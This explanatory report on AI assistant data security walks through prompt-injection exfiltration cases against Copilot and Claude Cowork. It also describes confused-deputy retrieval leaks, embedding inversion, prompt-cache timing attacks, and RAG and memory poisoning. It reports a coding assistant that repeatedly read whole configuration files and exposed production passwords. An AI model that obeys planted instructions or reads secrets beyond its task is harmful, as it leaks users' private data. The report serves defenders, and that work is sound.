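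Anthropic later described its fix in *How we contain Claude across products* (April 2026 or later), which doesn't state when the fix was introduced. A small program inside the virtual machine now intercepts every request to Anthropic's API and passes on only those that carry the temporary token Anthropic issued for that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those of any other program. In October, Rehberger had similarly recommended that Claude be able to communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

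According to Anthropic, the virtual machine worked as intended, and the weak part was the network filter that the company had written itself. None of these accounts reports a theft from a real user.

### Why did fixing one channel not prevent the next case?

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | Claude Cowork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry point | Email | Link to a genuine Microsoft site | Document with hidden text |
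| User's part | Asking Copilot a question | One click | Uploading the document and asking for an analysis |
| Data in reach | Mail and files that Copilot had retrieved | Mail, calendar, OneDrive and SharePoint | Files in the connected folder |
| Outgoing channel | Image request through Teams | Image request through Bing | Upload through Anthropic's API |
| Reported | January 2025 | Not published | October 2025 (code interpreter), January 2026 (Cowork) |
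| Fixed | May 2025 | By 4 June 2026 | After January 2026, exact date not published |
| Vendor's position | No customers affected, no action needed | Fully fixed, no action needed | At first out of scope, later a flaw in its own network filter |
| Known real use | None | None | None |

The bottom row is good news, but it's weaker evidence than it looks because a victim might never find out. Anthropic points out that when a planted instruction makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Criminals are also trying planted instructions elsewhere. Forever Security found a file containing them in its customer's Downloads folder, though that file was meant to install malware.

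Willison observes that vendors usually respond to these reports by closing the outgoing channel. This stops the reported attack, but the assistant still reads private files and untrusted text together, so the next attacker only needs to find another channel. EchoLeak and SearchLeak started differently, but both ended with an image request to a Microsoft service that would fetch any address. Closing the Teams route used in EchoLeak left the Bing route open for SearchLeak. Checking every allowed address for this behaviour after EchoLeak would probably have found Bing's image search, and Varonis now advises security teams to make this check.

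This mistake is easy to make because allowlists name addresses, while attackers care about what the service at an address can do. Anthropic now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that approving an address approves every function reachable through it. For Teams and Bing, the dangerous function was fetching other addresses, which isn't needed to show an image in a chat answer. The Cowork case is harder because file uploads are a normal use of Anthropic's API. Removing the address from the list would have broken the product, so Anthropic had to check whose account each upload was going to.

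The software that enforces the list can also have flaws. SecurityWeek reports two, since fixed, that let traffic past Claude Code's network filter. One caused the filter to allow all traffic when it was set to block all traffic.

Vendors also left the same entry point open in related products. Before SearchLeak, Varonis had used a crafted link against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack called Reprompt. The Next Web reports that Varonis told Microsoft about Reprompt in August 2025 and that Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Varonis was surprised to find that the technique still worked on Enterprise Search, which is supposed to have stronger protections. In August 2026 Microsoft patched CoSnitch, which Varonis also found. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) says CoSnitch affected both Copilot Personal and 365 Copilot.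 It also began with a crafted link, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that it planted false entries in Copilot's stored memory. The Cowork case differs from these incomplete fixes because Anthropic built a new product on an environment with a known vulnerability that had not been fixed.

About a year and a half after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, an email could still make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data through an image. On 3 December 2026, news sites reported ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Copilot found by Cato AI Labs. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), each began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering a normal request, as in EchoLeak. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot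 ran in a sandbox documented as blocking outgoing traffic. Microsoft fixed the three on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no case of their use in real attacks.

File contents can leak through features that don't look like a way to send data, such as external images. Willison (2026) describes a Microsoft case from May 2026 in which an agent could send messages containing such images. OneDrive can create download links that work without a login, so an attacker who received one in an image request could download the whole file, even if its contents were too long to fit in a web address.

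Anthropic has since moved Cowork's sessions from the user's computer to its own servers, but file contents can still leave in several ways. Cowork's network limits don't apply to web search, to the tool that fetches web pages, or to connectors, which link Claude to services such as email. With the page-fetching tool, Claude can open only addresses that the user supplied or a search returned, which keeps it from composing an address with a secret in it. However, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a flaw in this restriction in the ordinary Claude chat. Anthropic says the chance of a successful attack on Cowork is "still non-zero".

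Closing channels is still worth doing. SearchLeak needed three separate flaws, and fixing any one would have stopped it. Making models more resistant to prompt injection also helps, but attacks still succeed often enough that the outgoing channel matters. Anthropic reports that, on a public prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt.

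Reddy and Gujral compare possible defences against EchoLeak. They expect strict limits on image addresses to stop the theft even when the model follows the planted instruction, and they expect labelling outside text in the prompt not to be enough on its own. A note to the comparison mentions "our tests", but they state that they ran no experiments, so these expectations are informed judgements rather than results.

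They also suggest keeping outside emails out of answers about internal documents unless the user asks for them. This removes one of Willison's three conditions instead of blocking one more route for data to leave, and it would have stopped EchoLeak regardless of what was on the allowlist. However, Copilot would miss relevant messages from customers and suppliers. The restriction would not have stopped SearchLeak, where the attacker's instruction arrived as the employee's own search.

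## Does the model respect who may read which file?

In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the attacker could reach only what the targeted employee had permission to open. A file can also reach the wrong person without an attacker, when an assistant that can read all of a company's files answers someone who is allowed to read only some of them. The model can't reliably prevent this, because a passage in its prompt is the same no matter who is asking.

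### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if it uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper. *The Confused Deputy* describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own folder to record statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same folder. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the right to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

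Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sets of rights, its own and the user's, with no way to specify which it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the folder held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would write the debugging output using only the user's permission.

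*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example with an agent. An employee with no access to the personnel database asks the agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access because it needs the database for administrative work. An agent is a confused deputy when it opens a file that it is permitted to open but the user is not.

Agents are harder to secure than Hardy's compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model's decisions depend on its prompt and can vary, and that the improper request may be a sentence in a document instead of a command. Rights also pass through several programs. An agent that may only read invoices can pass a planted payment request to a second agent without mentioning its own read-only limit, and the payment service then receives a valid login.

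Giving an agent a tool for reading files doesn't settle which files it may read for a particular user, such as Ben in sales. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer restrict the list of tools, but none checks by default whether a particular call, with its specific details, is permitted. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain changed a payout to the attacker's account because the request had the right format. The study concerns payments, but the same reasoning applies to files. Developers can add the missing check, and Mellafe Zuvic argues that its rules must come from somewhere the model can't influence, since an instruction that corrupts the request could corrupt the rules too.

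Copilot avoids the problem by searching only with the signed-in employee's rights, provided that the search applies them correctly.

### Two employees and one index

Suppose Alice works in payroll, Ben works in sales, and their company keeps one vector index for everybody. Ben asks the assistant how the company decides bonuses. The assistant is set to put the three closest files into the prompt. The scores here are invented:

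| File | Closeness to the question | Alice may read | Ben may read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonuses by employee | 0.91 | Yes | No |
| Notes on the pay review | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Draft bonus budget | 0.85 | Yes | No |
| Staff handbook, bonus chapter | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
| Sales targets | 0.64 | No | Yes |
| Office map | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |

Without a permission check, the three payroll files go into Ben's prompt because they are the closest in meaning to his question. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) points out that a file can be relevant to a question even when the user isn't allowed to read it. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured how often this happens. They built an index of 300 artificial documents from three departments and asked 300 questions aimed at another department's material. Without checks, 98% to 100% of the questions brought back at least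 one forbidden passage. With checks, none did. The checks also worked against 90 prompts written to trick the assistant, which obtained forbidden text 62% to 80% of the time when there were no checks. The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a process that takes seconds.

The zeros follow almost by definition, because the software returns only what the permissions allow. They depend on the login system identifying the user correctly and on every passage having the right permissions. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites work in which some defences still leaked when 5% to 10% of the documents' labels were wrong.

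**Checking before retrieval.** The search considers only the three files Ben may read, so it never retrieves the payroll files, and the assistant answers from the handbook. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways to do this. A company can store the permissions with each passage, but when the rules change, it must update every affected passage, and until it finishes, someone who has lost access can still search the file. Or it can keep separate indexes, which isolates the most sensitive files well but requires duplicates of anything that several groups share. According to *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), filtering can also make fast indexes, which search only part of the data, miss relevant results.

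**If permissions are checked after retrieval**, the search returns the three payroll files and a filter removes them all, so Ben gets no answer even though the handbook has one. Fetching five files instead of three would fix this example, but the number of extra files has to grow with the index. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many passages as they needed. With 100 passages in the index, all the relevant ones were still in the top five after filtering. With 1,000 passages, only 10% were, and with 50,000, only 0.2%. No forbidden text got through at any index size.

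Engineers disagree about whether late checking is also less safe. OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, describes it as the most common method and says that checking either before or after the search keeps unauthorised documents from the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* calls late checks far riskier, citing a finding by Namboothiri that they expose unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. The two seem to differ mainly in what they count as exposure. Even if the filter works and Ben sees nothing, the payroll files have already left the index and may pass through a ranking model or a log before the filter removes them. A single error in the filter then puts them in the prompt. It is sensible to check before the search and keep a later filter as a backup, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* does.

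The company could also leave the decision to a model, either by putting the payroll files in the prompt and telling the model not to reveal them to Ben, or by asking it to judge which files suit Ben's role. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a model as a role filter and reports 85% accuracy. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that a simple fixed filter did slightly better on the same task. A 15% error rate may be tolerable for sorting mail, but it is too high for payroll. In database tests, *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) found that stricter models, which leaked less often, also refused requests they should have granted.

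*Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes a gate between the model and the files. The gate controls access based only on who is asking and a policy that a responsible person has written. It doesn't process the wording of the request, so clever phrasing can't influence it.

Correctly checking the permissions of the person asking may not be enough when other people can see the answer. If Alice asks about bonuses in a group chat that includes Ben, the assistant has to consider Ben's permissions too. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* applies this rule to an assistant's stored memories, adding an item to the prompt only if everyone present may see it. Permission checks also don't make a file safe to read. As *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes, a document that Ben may open can still contain planted instructions.

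### Why an instruction to keep a secret is not access control

A model may obey an instruction not to mention something and still give it away. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested this in May 2026 with seven large models. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. They repeated this for 15 words, including "violin", "patience" and "invoice". The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one written with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

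No story contained its secret word, but the reader picked correctly in 79% of comparisons for Meta's Llama 4 and 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's secret word was "violin", it described a slender stringed instrument and a bow. In a harder test, the reader had 20 guesses and no options, and it named Opus's exact word in 14 of 30 trials.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42% and 45%, below the 50% expected by chance. Holtzman and West also count these as leaks, because a reader who is wrong more often than chance can beat chance by reversing each answer. That is fair for GPT-5.4, but the evidence for Gemini is thin because its score is close to 50% and a related test found no leak.

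Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, but the one with 70 billion reached 84%. Google's Gemma 3 went from 59% with 4 billion parameters to between 83% and 84% with 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West place the jump between 8 and 12 billion, but they tested no family at both sizes, so the threshold is uncertain. They suggest that larger models attend better to the prompt and write more varied stories, which leaves more choices for the secret to influence. If so, a company can't expect a more capable model to solve the problem.

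A stronger instruction, to avoid every theme connected with the secret, mostly changed the direction of the leak. When hiding "patience", Opus wrote about a man smashing plates and driving too fast. Six of the seven models now scored below chance, so a reader who knew about the instruction could again reverse the answer. The instruction also helped by making the exact word harder to guess. Across all seven models, readers with no options to choose from named it in 2 of 210 trials, down from 45.

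These were single words in fiction, where the writer chooses everything. No model leaked anything in short jokes, and only Llama 4 did in five-paragraph essays. The study doesn't show that Ben could work out salaries from a summary of the handbook. A 2024 test by Mireshghallah and colleagues, which Holtzman and West cite, gives a more direct warning. The models tested revealed private information 39% to 57% of the time despite instructions to protect it. Newer models probably do better, but the company can avoid this risk by keeping the payroll files out of Ben's prompt.

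### Labelled mail that Copilot should have left alone

Permissions determine who may open a file, but companies also want to control what happens to it afterwards. In Microsoft 365, they can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to a document or email. A label can also encrypt the file and set usage rights, such as a right to view the text but not to copy it. Copilot is supposed to use the text of such a file only if the employee has the right to copy it as well as view it. (Who holds the encryption keys is a separate matter.)

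Administrators can add data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which block certain uses of labelled material. One rule stops Copilot from using anything labelled Confidential, even when the person asking wrote it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the rule working on a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal message but couldn't disclose the content, which still revealed that the message existed.

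In early 2026 this rule failed for two mail folders. On 21 January, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails in Sent Items and Drafts. Microsoft issued a service notice, CW1226324, on 3 February and blamed a code error. By 10 February it was rolling out a fix, which it expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. BleepingComputer made the problem public on 18 February, according to CPO Magazine (2026). It is unclear when the error began, and Office365ITPros called on Microsoft to explain whether it had always been there.

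According to TahawulTech, Microsoft told BBC News that the Copilot error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see". This is plausible because the user had written the emails. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) adds that Copilot presumably read whole threads, including other people's messages, but the user would normally have had those too. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) says the bug "led to privacy breaches", which goes further than the evidence if it means someone read another person's mail.

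However, Microsoft's statement is only about who could read the mail. Ben already had permission to read his own sent mail. The company had set the rule to keep labelled text out of Copilot, and Copilot processed it anyway. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is true only in the sense that the settings were still there. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* describes the bug as, in effect, a bypass of DLP rules. It suggests that people overlooked the notice for two weeks because Microsoft described the problem so mildly, as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages".

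The distinction matters because an employee could paste a summary into a document that lacks the label. A planted instruction that took over Copilot during those weeks could also have reached mail that the rule was meant to keep from Copilot. Nobody has reported that either happened.

The error also raises doubts about testing. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so that folder should have been easy to test. Some experts cited by TahawulTech blame how quickly companies add AI features. Melissa Ruzzi of the security firm AppOmni told TechInformed that companies need to examine how software handles data and its labels before passing them to AI.

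### Oversharing

Copilot can apply every permission correctly and still show Ben the bonus list, if someone has given the whole company access to it. Administrators call this oversharing. It often starts when a manager opens a folder to everyone because that is quicker than listing names, and then forgets about it. Copilot can bring up the list when Ben asks an ordinary question about bonuses, whereas before he would have had to know about the folder or come across it by chance.

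None of the checks in the worked example would help, since Ben's column in the table would contain "Yes". Oversharing also makes attacks such as SearchLeak worse, because an attacker can use any employee to reach every folder that is open to everyone.

The proper remedy is to correct the permissions, but a large company may have thousands of shared sites to review. While the review is under way, Office365ITPros recommends Restricted Content Discovery, a setting included with Copilot licences that hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot. The setting leaves permissions unchanged, so Ben can still open the list directly if he has the link. Administrators also have to know which sites are sensitive, and they are likely to miss a forgotten folder.

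### Flaws in checking the path

For an assistant on one person's machine, the access rule is often a list of approved folders. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, and its project publishes a reference server for files. The server is an ordinary program meant to limit the model to folders the user has approved. In July 2025 the project disclosed two flaws, both found by Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate, that let requests reach files outside those folders.

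One flaw was in how the server compared paths, the full addresses of files. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the server could accept an unapproved folder if its path began with the path of an approved one. If Alice had approved a folder named "tax", the server would also accept a neighbouring folder named "tax-private". *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw high severity, 7.3 out of 10.

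The other flaw involved symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-53109*, the server didn't properly work out where a link led before checking whether that location was permitted, so a link inside an approved folder could open a file outside it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and its record of the first flaw both advise users to upgrade to version 2025.7.1, which fixes both flaws. The general remedy is to find the real location first and then compare complete folder names, not just the opening characters.

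Both mistakes are decades old and unrelated to language models, but a model makes them easier to exploit because a planted instruction can get it to request a path that the user would never have typed. The server is then a confused deputy, since it normally runs with all of Alice's rights and the operating system allows the request once the server's own check fails. A file system built for agents can enforce path rules itself, so that less depends on one program's check.

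## What can be read from or planted in the copies made of a file?

The permissions on Alice's tax letter apply only to the original file. Once an assistant has summarised the letter, all or part of its text is also stored in several other places, and most of those copies remain after Alice deletes the letter.

| Copy | Who holds it | How long it usually lasts | Does deleting the file delete it? |
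| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and answer in the provider's logs | Model provider | Up to 30 days | No |
| Saved conversation | Model provider | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | No |
| File or vector index uploaded to the provider | Model provider | Until the customer deletes it | No |
| Cached computation | Model provider | At most 24 hours at OpenAI | No, but it soon expires |
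| Embeddings and text in the user's own index | User or employer | Until the index changes | Only if the indexing software removes the entry |
| Earlier versions and session transcripts | User's machine | Varies, 30 days for Claude Code transcripts | No |
| Long-term memory | Provider or user's machine | Until someone removes the entry | No |

Cached computation means the intermediate results a provider keeps to avoid processing the same text twice. Long-term memory means the notes an assistant keeps between conversations. Someone who can read one of these copies may not need the letter itself. Write access to the index or the memory is enough to change the assistant's later answers.

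### How long do providers keep prompts?

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these logs may contain whole prompts and answers. Files and vector indexes that a customer uploads have no such limit. If Alice's software put the tax letter in an index hosted by OpenAI and she later deletes the original, the hosted copy stays until the software deletes it. OpenAI then takes 30 days to remove the index from its servers.

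Anthropic's terms for businesses are similar. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days but keeps conversations in its chat products until the user deletes them. If its automated systems flag a conversation as breaking its rules, it can keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. A security consultant's files might be flagged, though a tax letter is unlikely to be.

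Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that when consumers let Anthropic train on their chats, deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from a training run already under way or a finished model.

Some business customers can arrange zero data retention, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's hosted files and vector indexes. Anything an agent sends to an outside tool falls under that tool's policy.

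In 2026 it also became harder to use the strongest models with zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' retention for Mythos-class models from 9 June, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. By default no employee can read the retained text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

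OpenAI took a different approach to the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys the customer controls. Anthropic has since moved in this direction. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that on 23 November the company began letting enterprise customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers. This is a real gain for businesses that worry about their provider, but for Alice it means that her employer holds the copy instead.

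### When a court overrides the deletion date

All these terms make an exception for legal obligations, and a copyright lawsuit has shown how large that exception can be. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, and other news organisations joined the suit. On 13 May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025), called the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented".

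According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also did not affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs. If an affected user deleted a chat about a tax letter in June 2025, OpenAI would still have had it in July.

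OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), filed on 9 October. OpenAI must still keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, many of them news sites. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can open the data it set aside, and that as of October 2025 it had given none of it to the Times or the court.

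Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, sampled from the tens of billions it keeps in the normal course of business. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. The court required the whole sample, and considered the sample's reduced size, the removal of identifying details and a protective order enough to safeguard privacy. But removing Alice's name from a pasted tax letter may not hide her identity if the letter still gives her employer, salary and town.

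Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports an order in March 2026 for another 88 million logs. In July the news outlets asked the court to punish OpenAI for what one of their lawyers called "hiding and destroying evidence", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

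### Passwords that go along with the file

An agent can put a secret in all these logs even when no attacker is involved and it follows its instructions. Programs keep their settings in configuration files, where a database password is often a few lines from harmless settings such as the database's address. If a developer asks why a program can't connect, the agent may need only the address. But the simplest way to get it is to read the whole file, which also sends the password to the provider and records it in the session transcript.

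*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed live passwords during a routine code review. It couldn't find its configuration file, so it collected all the variables set on the computer. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, and it exposed passwords for production systems and access tokens for human-resources software. The repetition is unsurprising if each session starts with no record of the last one's mistakes.

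Passwords also end up in saved approvals. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the program stores the command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project. A developer who publishes the project also publishes the password. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 different secrets in 1,994 public projects, including database passwords and login keys. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports 1,122 exposed copies of the settings file.

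According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), Apiiro found the rest of the secrets in shared settings files, in agents' chat transcripts that developers had stored with their projects, and in the projects' version histories. Removing a settings file from the current version of a project leaves the password in earlier versions, so the only reliable remedy is to change the password.

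Software can scan for secrets before it sends a prompt. This works well for access keys, which tend to have a recognisable format, but badly for passwords that look like ordinary words. It is safer to keep passwords out of any file the agent can read and let another program supply them when needed.

### How can someone turn an embedding back into text?

An embedding is useful for search only because it preserves the meaning of the text. An attacker can recover much of that meaning, even though the embedding looks unreadable. Researchers call this embedding inversion.

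Suppose someone has stolen the embedding of one sentence in Alice's letter. They can measure how close a guess is in the same way that many search systems do, with the cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. The answer is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and smaller the more they diverge. The attack then goes round a loop:

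1. A model writes a guess at the text, based on the stolen embedding.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that the victim used.
3. The attacker compares the new embedding with the stolen one.
4. A second model, trained for this purpose, looks at the guess and at both embeddings and writes a corrected guess, which goes back to step 2.

For example, the guess "a letter about money" might score 0.70, "Alice owes the tax office money" 0.90 and "Alice owes £4,200 in tax" 0.99 (the numbers are invented). The attacker can tell from the score whether a change brought the guess closer, so they don't need to know anything about the letter beforehand.

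*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) introduced a method that recovers text from its embedding by guessing the text and then correcting the guess. The method recovered 92% of 32-token texts (roughly 25 English words) exactly, while a model that guessed once without correcting did poorly. It also recovered people's full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

To carry out that attack, an attacker had to know which embedding model the victim used, be able to run it, and train a new inversion model for it on millions of texts. Exact recovery was also much rarer for longer passages, and most indexes store passages far longer than 25 words. In 2023 a company could reasonably regard inversion as a threat mainly from well-prepared attackers.

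Work in 2025 removed most of these requirements. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva) reached its best performance with only about 1,000 texts and their embeddings, and none of the defences tested in the paper was effective. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov) did not need a separate inversion model for each embedding model, although the attacker still had to be able to run the victim's embedding model.

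*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) went further, with a method that needs neither the victim's embedding model nor any matching pairs of text and embedding. It relies on different embedding models arranging texts in similar ways. Most of them place a letter about tax near a payslip and far from a recipe, even though the numbers in their embeddings are unrelated. The method learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's by making the results statistically similar to genuine ones while preserving the distances between them. The attacker can then recover text with an inversion method built for a model they have. In tests on company emails, the recovered text revealed some information about as many as 80% of the emails for some pairs of models.

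The later methods mostly recover the subject, names and gist of a text rather than an exact copy, and they would often get a tax number wrong. The translation method also has to learn from a large collection of embeddings. One entry would not be enough, so a thief would need to steal the whole index, as happens when an attacker breaks into a database.

*Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey since extended to cover work up to May 2026, lists extraction from embeddings and indexes among the risks of retrieval. An index should therefore have the same protection as the files. Many systems, including LSFS, store the plain text beside each embedding, so an attacker who can read the index has little need to invert the embeddings. Removing that text helps only somewhat, and searching encrypted embeddings still takes a lot of computation.

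### What a fast answer can reveal

A model must process the whole prompt before it writes its first word. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a developer's standing instructions or a long document that a user asks about several times. Providers therefore cache the results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. The second answer starts sooner and costs less to produce.

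If different customers share the cache, an attacker can test whether someone has recently submitted a certain text by submitting it too and timing the answer. If the answer to a prompt of that length normally starts after 900 milliseconds and this one starts after 300, somebody has probably sent the text before. A standard letter from a tax office is vulnerable to this attack because the attacker can guess everything in it except a name and a few figures, and then try the likely values one at a time.

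In practice the attack is difficult. The cache matches from the start of the prompt, so the attacker must also correctly reproduce everything before the secret, including any hidden instructions from the developer. Network delays make the measurements less precise. Repeating a guess doesn't help much, because the attacker's own first try puts the text in the cache.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between customers. The audit compared response times for prompts that should and should not have been in the cache, and did not extract anyone's text. *SoK* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack by Zheng and colleagues that aimed to reconstruct private inputs by combining such timings with a model of which words tend to go together.

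Providers can prevent this by adding the customer's identity to each cache entry, so a stranger who sends identical text gets no match and waits the full 900 milliseconds. Isolating the caches this way means repeating some computation. Several providers changed their caching after Gu and colleagues warned them, and OpenAI now states that organisations don't share caches with one another.

If caches are isolated by organisation, Alice and Ben still share one when their company uses a single account, so Ben could in principle test guesses about the payroll files. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its isolation from organisations to workspaces, which are divisions within a customer's account, so a company could give payroll its own workspace. Isolation doesn't prevent every timing leak, since the size and timing of encrypted traffic can also reveal information to an observer on the network.

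The cached data is sensitive. Ma and colleagues also cite research that recovered prompts from the intermediate results machines exchange when they run a model together. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company's stored cache is encrypted, stays on the machine that did the computation and lasts no more than 24 hours.

### How does a false document get into an answer?

Attackers can also use an index to change what an assistant tells people. Indexing software adds new files automatically, so an attacker only needs to get a document into a shared folder, mailbox or wiki that the software covers, and doesn't have to break into the index itself.

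*PoisonedRAG* (Zou and colleagues, 2024) set out two conditions that a planted document must meet. The search has to retrieve it for the attacker's chosen question, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. The attack uses a separate part of the planted text for each condition. One part resembles the expected question, so its embedding is close to the question's, and the other states the false answer plausibly. Suppose Alice asks which bank account her company pays its cleaners into. A planted notice about "our cleaners' bank account" could rank above the genuine contract, which mentions the account only once, on page nine.

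The attack produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time with five planted texts for each question, in collections of up to millions of texts. A large collection gives little protection because the model receives only the few texts closest to the question. In the main tests it received five, so the planted texts could fill every place. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that needs only one planted text for each question.

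Unlike indirect prompt injection, this attack can work with a planted document that contains false information but no instructions. A classifier that looks for commands addressed to a model won't detect it, and training the model to ignore such commands doesn't help, because the model is supposed to rely on the company's documents.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. The attacks worked well on standard question sets, but much less well on expanded versions with more text relevant to each question. This suggests that the 90% figure overstates the danger for subjects that a company has documented many times. None of the defences gave robust protection.

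Personal files are a harder case, because most facts in them appear only once. This also weakens RobustRAG (Xiang and colleagues, 2024), a defence in which the model answers from each retrieved passage separately and software combines the answers. The combined answer is correct when four genuine passages agree and one planted passage differs, but if only one genuine document gives the cleaners' account number, one planted document with a different number is enough for a tie.

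Controlling who can add to the index is therefore more promising than trying to recognise falsehoods. A company can let the assistant take bank details only from a folder that the finance department maintains, and show the source of each answer so that Alice can check it. Anyone who deletes a false document must also remove its entry from the index, or the assistant can keep quoting a file that no longer exists.

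### False entries in an agent's memory

Long-term memory is a small index that the assistant writes for itself. A false entry can reach it through a document or web page that the assistant reads once, and then affect conversations unrelated to that page. If the entry gives a false new email address for Alice's accountant, the assistant may use it months later, and Alice will find nothing wrong in her files.

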